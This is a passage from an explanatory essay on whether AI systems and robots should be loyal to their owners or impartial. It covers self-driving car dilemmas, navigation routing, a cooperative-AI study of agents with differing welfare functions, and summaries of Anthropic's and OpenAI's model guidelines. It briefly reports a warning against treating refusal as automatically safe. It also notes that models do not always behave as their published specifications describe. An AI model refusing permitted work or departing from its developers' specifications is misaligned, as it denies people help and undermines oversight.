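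Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and a calculation shows when it is one. Suppose that once a year, for every million people, a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, and that everybody drives and walks equally often. If all cars minimise deaths, each person's yearly chance of dying this way is one in a million. If all cars protect their passengers, it is ten in a million. A person who alone switches to a protective car removes her own risk as a passenger but adds ten times as much risk for others. She would need an α of only 1/10 to prefer the car that minimises deaths.

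A mother who values her daughter's life as much as her own would need an α of 1/5 if her daughter were in the car too and the same ten pedestrians were on the road. This fits the finding that participants judged the sacrifice less moral when they imagined a family member in the car. But someone who drives everywhere and hardly ever walks is safest if every car protects its passengers, so she has a conflict of interest with pedestrians rather than a social dilemma.

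The surveys also asked 376 participants how strongly they supported legally requiring the sacrifice. Average support stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. Another 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, and the median was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the law could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

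Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would prevent 900 of them if everyone used them. If half of all drivers switch, the cars prevent about 450 deaths. Now suppose a law requiring cars to minimise deaths would save another ten lives if everyone switched, but it deters some drivers, so only 40% switch. The cars then prevent about 364 deaths. A utilitarian lawmaker could therefore have good reason to allow cars that aren't utilitarian.

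The participants answered hypothetical questions for 25 cents, and they weren't necessarily representative of the US population. The scenarios also specified exactly who would die, information a real car wouldn't have. Bonnefon and colleagues add that opinion was at a very early stage and might change.

*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, a 2021 reanalysis, notes that participants who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred the one that minimised deaths, and that most cars carry only the driver. If both points hold, the dilemma may be weaker than the overall result suggests. But a family that owns one car must also choose it for journeys with children.

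People in a virtual driving experiment also tended to act as the survey participants said cars should. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants choose between two lanes with different obstacles, and one condition involved self-sacrifice. Participants generally spared as many of the simulated people as they could. However, they risked nothing themselves and weren't asked which car they would buy.

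### Routing for the whole city

Navigation services make the same choice far more often, but it affects travel times rather than lives. According to *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021), most look for the fastest route for the individual user, even if this sends drivers off a highway and through local streets to save a few minutes.

Suppose half the drivers on Pigou's two roads use a navigation service and always follow its directions, while everyone else takes whichever road is faster. The table shows average travel times in minutes for three objectives the service could have.

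| What the service minimises | Its users | Other drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's own time | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Its users' total time | 52.5 | 45 | 48.75 |
| All drivers' total time | 60 | 30 | 45 |

To minimise the total travel time of all drivers, the service has to send all its users along the wide road. They gain nothing compared with selfish routing, while the other drivers each save half an hour. A user could save almost half an hour by deleting the app, and a rival could win customers by promising each of them the fastest route. If everyone switched to the rival, every driver would need an hour again.

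A service that minimises its users' total time sends half of them along each road. Its objective ignores other drivers, yet it recovers three-quarters of the 15 minutes that selfish routing wastes, because it counts the delays its users cause one another. The more of the traffic it handles, the closer its objective is to the city's, and the two would be the same if it handled all the traffic. Even then, a driver on the wide road could save time by ignoring the directions.

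Several competing services may not spread traffic better than one. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that different services recommended routes that were between 68% and 97% similar.

The city also has to decide what to minimise. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes studies in which the fastest routes weren't always the most sustainable, and in which sustainable routing might cut fuel use by about 5%. Routing drivers away from high-accident areas sends traffic through other neighbourhoods. So two services that both try to serve the whole city could still give drivers different directions.

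### Impartial machines that can't agree

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for machines that different parties train separately. In one of their games, two machines have to choose the same option, or their owners, whom we can call Ann and Bob, both get nothing.

| | Ann | Bob | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
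|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose A** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Both choose B** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Shared coin toss between A and B (expected payoffs)** | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A gives the largest total, B gives the largest minimum, and the coin toss gives the largest product. If Ann's machine maximises the total and Bob's maximises the minimum, Ann's chooses A, Bob's chooses B, and both owners get 0. Each machine is impartial, since its welfare function would give the same score if Ann and Bob swapped payoffs.

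Two machines that both maximise total utility can still rank outcomes differently if they use different scales for people's utilities. If Bob's machine counts each unit of his utility as three of Ann's, it ranks B higher, by 8 to 7.

Impartiality does rule out some demands. If one option gives Ann 15 and Bob 10, and the other gives Ann 1 and Bob 11, no reasonable impartial rule would choose the second. If one option gives Ann 3 and Bob 2, and the other gives Ann 2 and Bob 3, every such rule would recommend tossing a fair coin. Cases between these two are harder to decide.

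Stastny and colleagues tested two kinds of learning agent. Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game with coins. In two games like Ann and Bob's, separately trained agents that used the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together. Those that used different welfare functions did much worse.

One of these games took place on a grid with two kinds of coin. The agents had to work together to collect one kind, which gave the highest total but benefited one agent more. The other kind was for a single agent. An agent trained to reduce inequality would let the disadvantaged agent take some of these coins, while one trained to maximise the total could mistake taking them for defection and punish it.

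In Ann and Bob's game, a machine designed only to maximize the total, with an accurate model of the situation, would choose B once it detected that the other machine would not switch from B, since a total of 4 is better than 0. The agents in the experiment could not respond this way. Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that accept several welfare functions and pick again at random from their list when they detect that the other agent is using a different function. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

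But a flexible machine can leave its owner with less. If Ann's machine accepts both A and B but Bob's accepts only B, they settle on B, and Ann gets 2 instead of 4. Each owner would do better with an inflexible machine if the other's were flexible, but if both choose inflexible machines, they get nothing. Stastny and colleagues also assumed that each agent knows the other's rewards. Real owners could hide or misstate what they want, which would make agreement even harder.

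### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers have published how they want their models to handle such conflicts. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Claude's principals, whom it acts for, from others whose interests it should consider. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent the other side's interests.

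Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. When what a user wants conflicts with the wellbeing of others, Claude should weigh how likely, severe, widespread and reversible the harm is, and whether Claude would cause it directly or only help someone else cause it. Anthropic also warns against treating refusal as automatically safe, because failing to help has downsides too.

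This resembles the solution in the comment on Hanson's review, in which Robbie works for Harriet but avoids harming others. Claude doesn't have to leave its user to help a needier stranger, so Russell's reason why nobody would buy a utilitarian robot doesn't apply. But Anthropic leaves much of the weighing to Claude's judgement and provides no welfare function, so two people could reasonably disagree about what Claude should do in a given case.

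OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect OpenAI's ability to operate. When these conflict, a chain of command determines which instructions the model should follow. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* explained that, in an earlier version, OpenAI's own rules came first, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI repeated the three goals in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). The main changes it announced in August in its *Model Release Notes* concerned other matters, such as how models should treat teenagers.

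OpenAI's goal concerns serious harm, whereas much of the harm Russell worries about is minor each time and becomes intolerable only when many machines cause it. Anthropic's list includes how many people a harm affects, but an assistant that considers one request at a time may still miss the harm from millions of similar requests. Each request may add little harm, just as a single driver barely slows anyone on Pigou's narrow road.

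Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Anthropic keeps ultimate authority over the principals, so even a loyal assistant isn't loyal only to the person using it. An article in Lawfare criticises the company for keeping this authority while saying little about what it means for developers and users.

### The case for loyalty and the case for impartiality

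A loyal machine can serve its owner well partly because it knows her. Suppose Robbie can spend an hour either on a job it knows is worth 10 units to Harriet or on helping a stranger who claims the help is worth 16. If half of such claims are true and the help is worth nothing in the other cases, helping the stranger is worth 8 units on average, so a utilitarian Robbie should do Harriet's job. If Robbie instead helped whoever claimed the greatest need, strangers would learn to exaggerate, and their claims would become less reliable.

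This argument fails when the need is obvious. If a stranger collapses in front of Robbie, not knowing the stranger is no reason to carry on with Harriet's shopping. The argument also assumes that the stranger has someone else to turn to. That would be true if everybody had a loyal machine that knew them well, but otherwise the people without one would have nobody.

Trust is another reason for loyalty. Harriet may not tell Robbie about an illness if Robbie would tell her insurer whenever this seemed to benefit the insurer's other customers slightly more than it hurt her. She would then get worse help from Robbie, and the other customers would gain nothing.

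Loyalty also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. If Robbie harms a neighbour on Harriet's instructions, the neighbour knows to complain to Harriet. If Robbie was weighing everyone's welfare, Harriet can say that she never asked for this, and the company that made Robbie can say that the harm served the greater good. The company would also have decided how the robot in every customer's household compares one person's gain with another's. People who disagree about such comparisons have good reason not to leave them to a manufacturer.

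The case for impartiality is strongest when many copies of the same machine affect one another. A company that sells a million loyal robots is in a similar position to the navigation service, because much of the harm each robot does falls on the company's other customers. The company can make all its customers better off by programming the robots not to jump queues. If rich people can buy more capable robots than poor people, loyalty will also tend to widen the gap between them, since the better robot will usually win when two owners' interests conflict.

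Honest machines can recover some of the loss while still working for their own side. In the fourth section's example, the owner of a piano worth £40 to her might claim that it was worth £55, and lose a buyer who would have paid £50. If both sides used assistants that answered truthfully when asked what the piano was worth to their side, the assistants could agree to trade whenever the buyer valued it more, at a price halfway between the two values. But the seller would then have a reason to tell her own assistant that the piano was worth £55 to her, in order to get a higher price.
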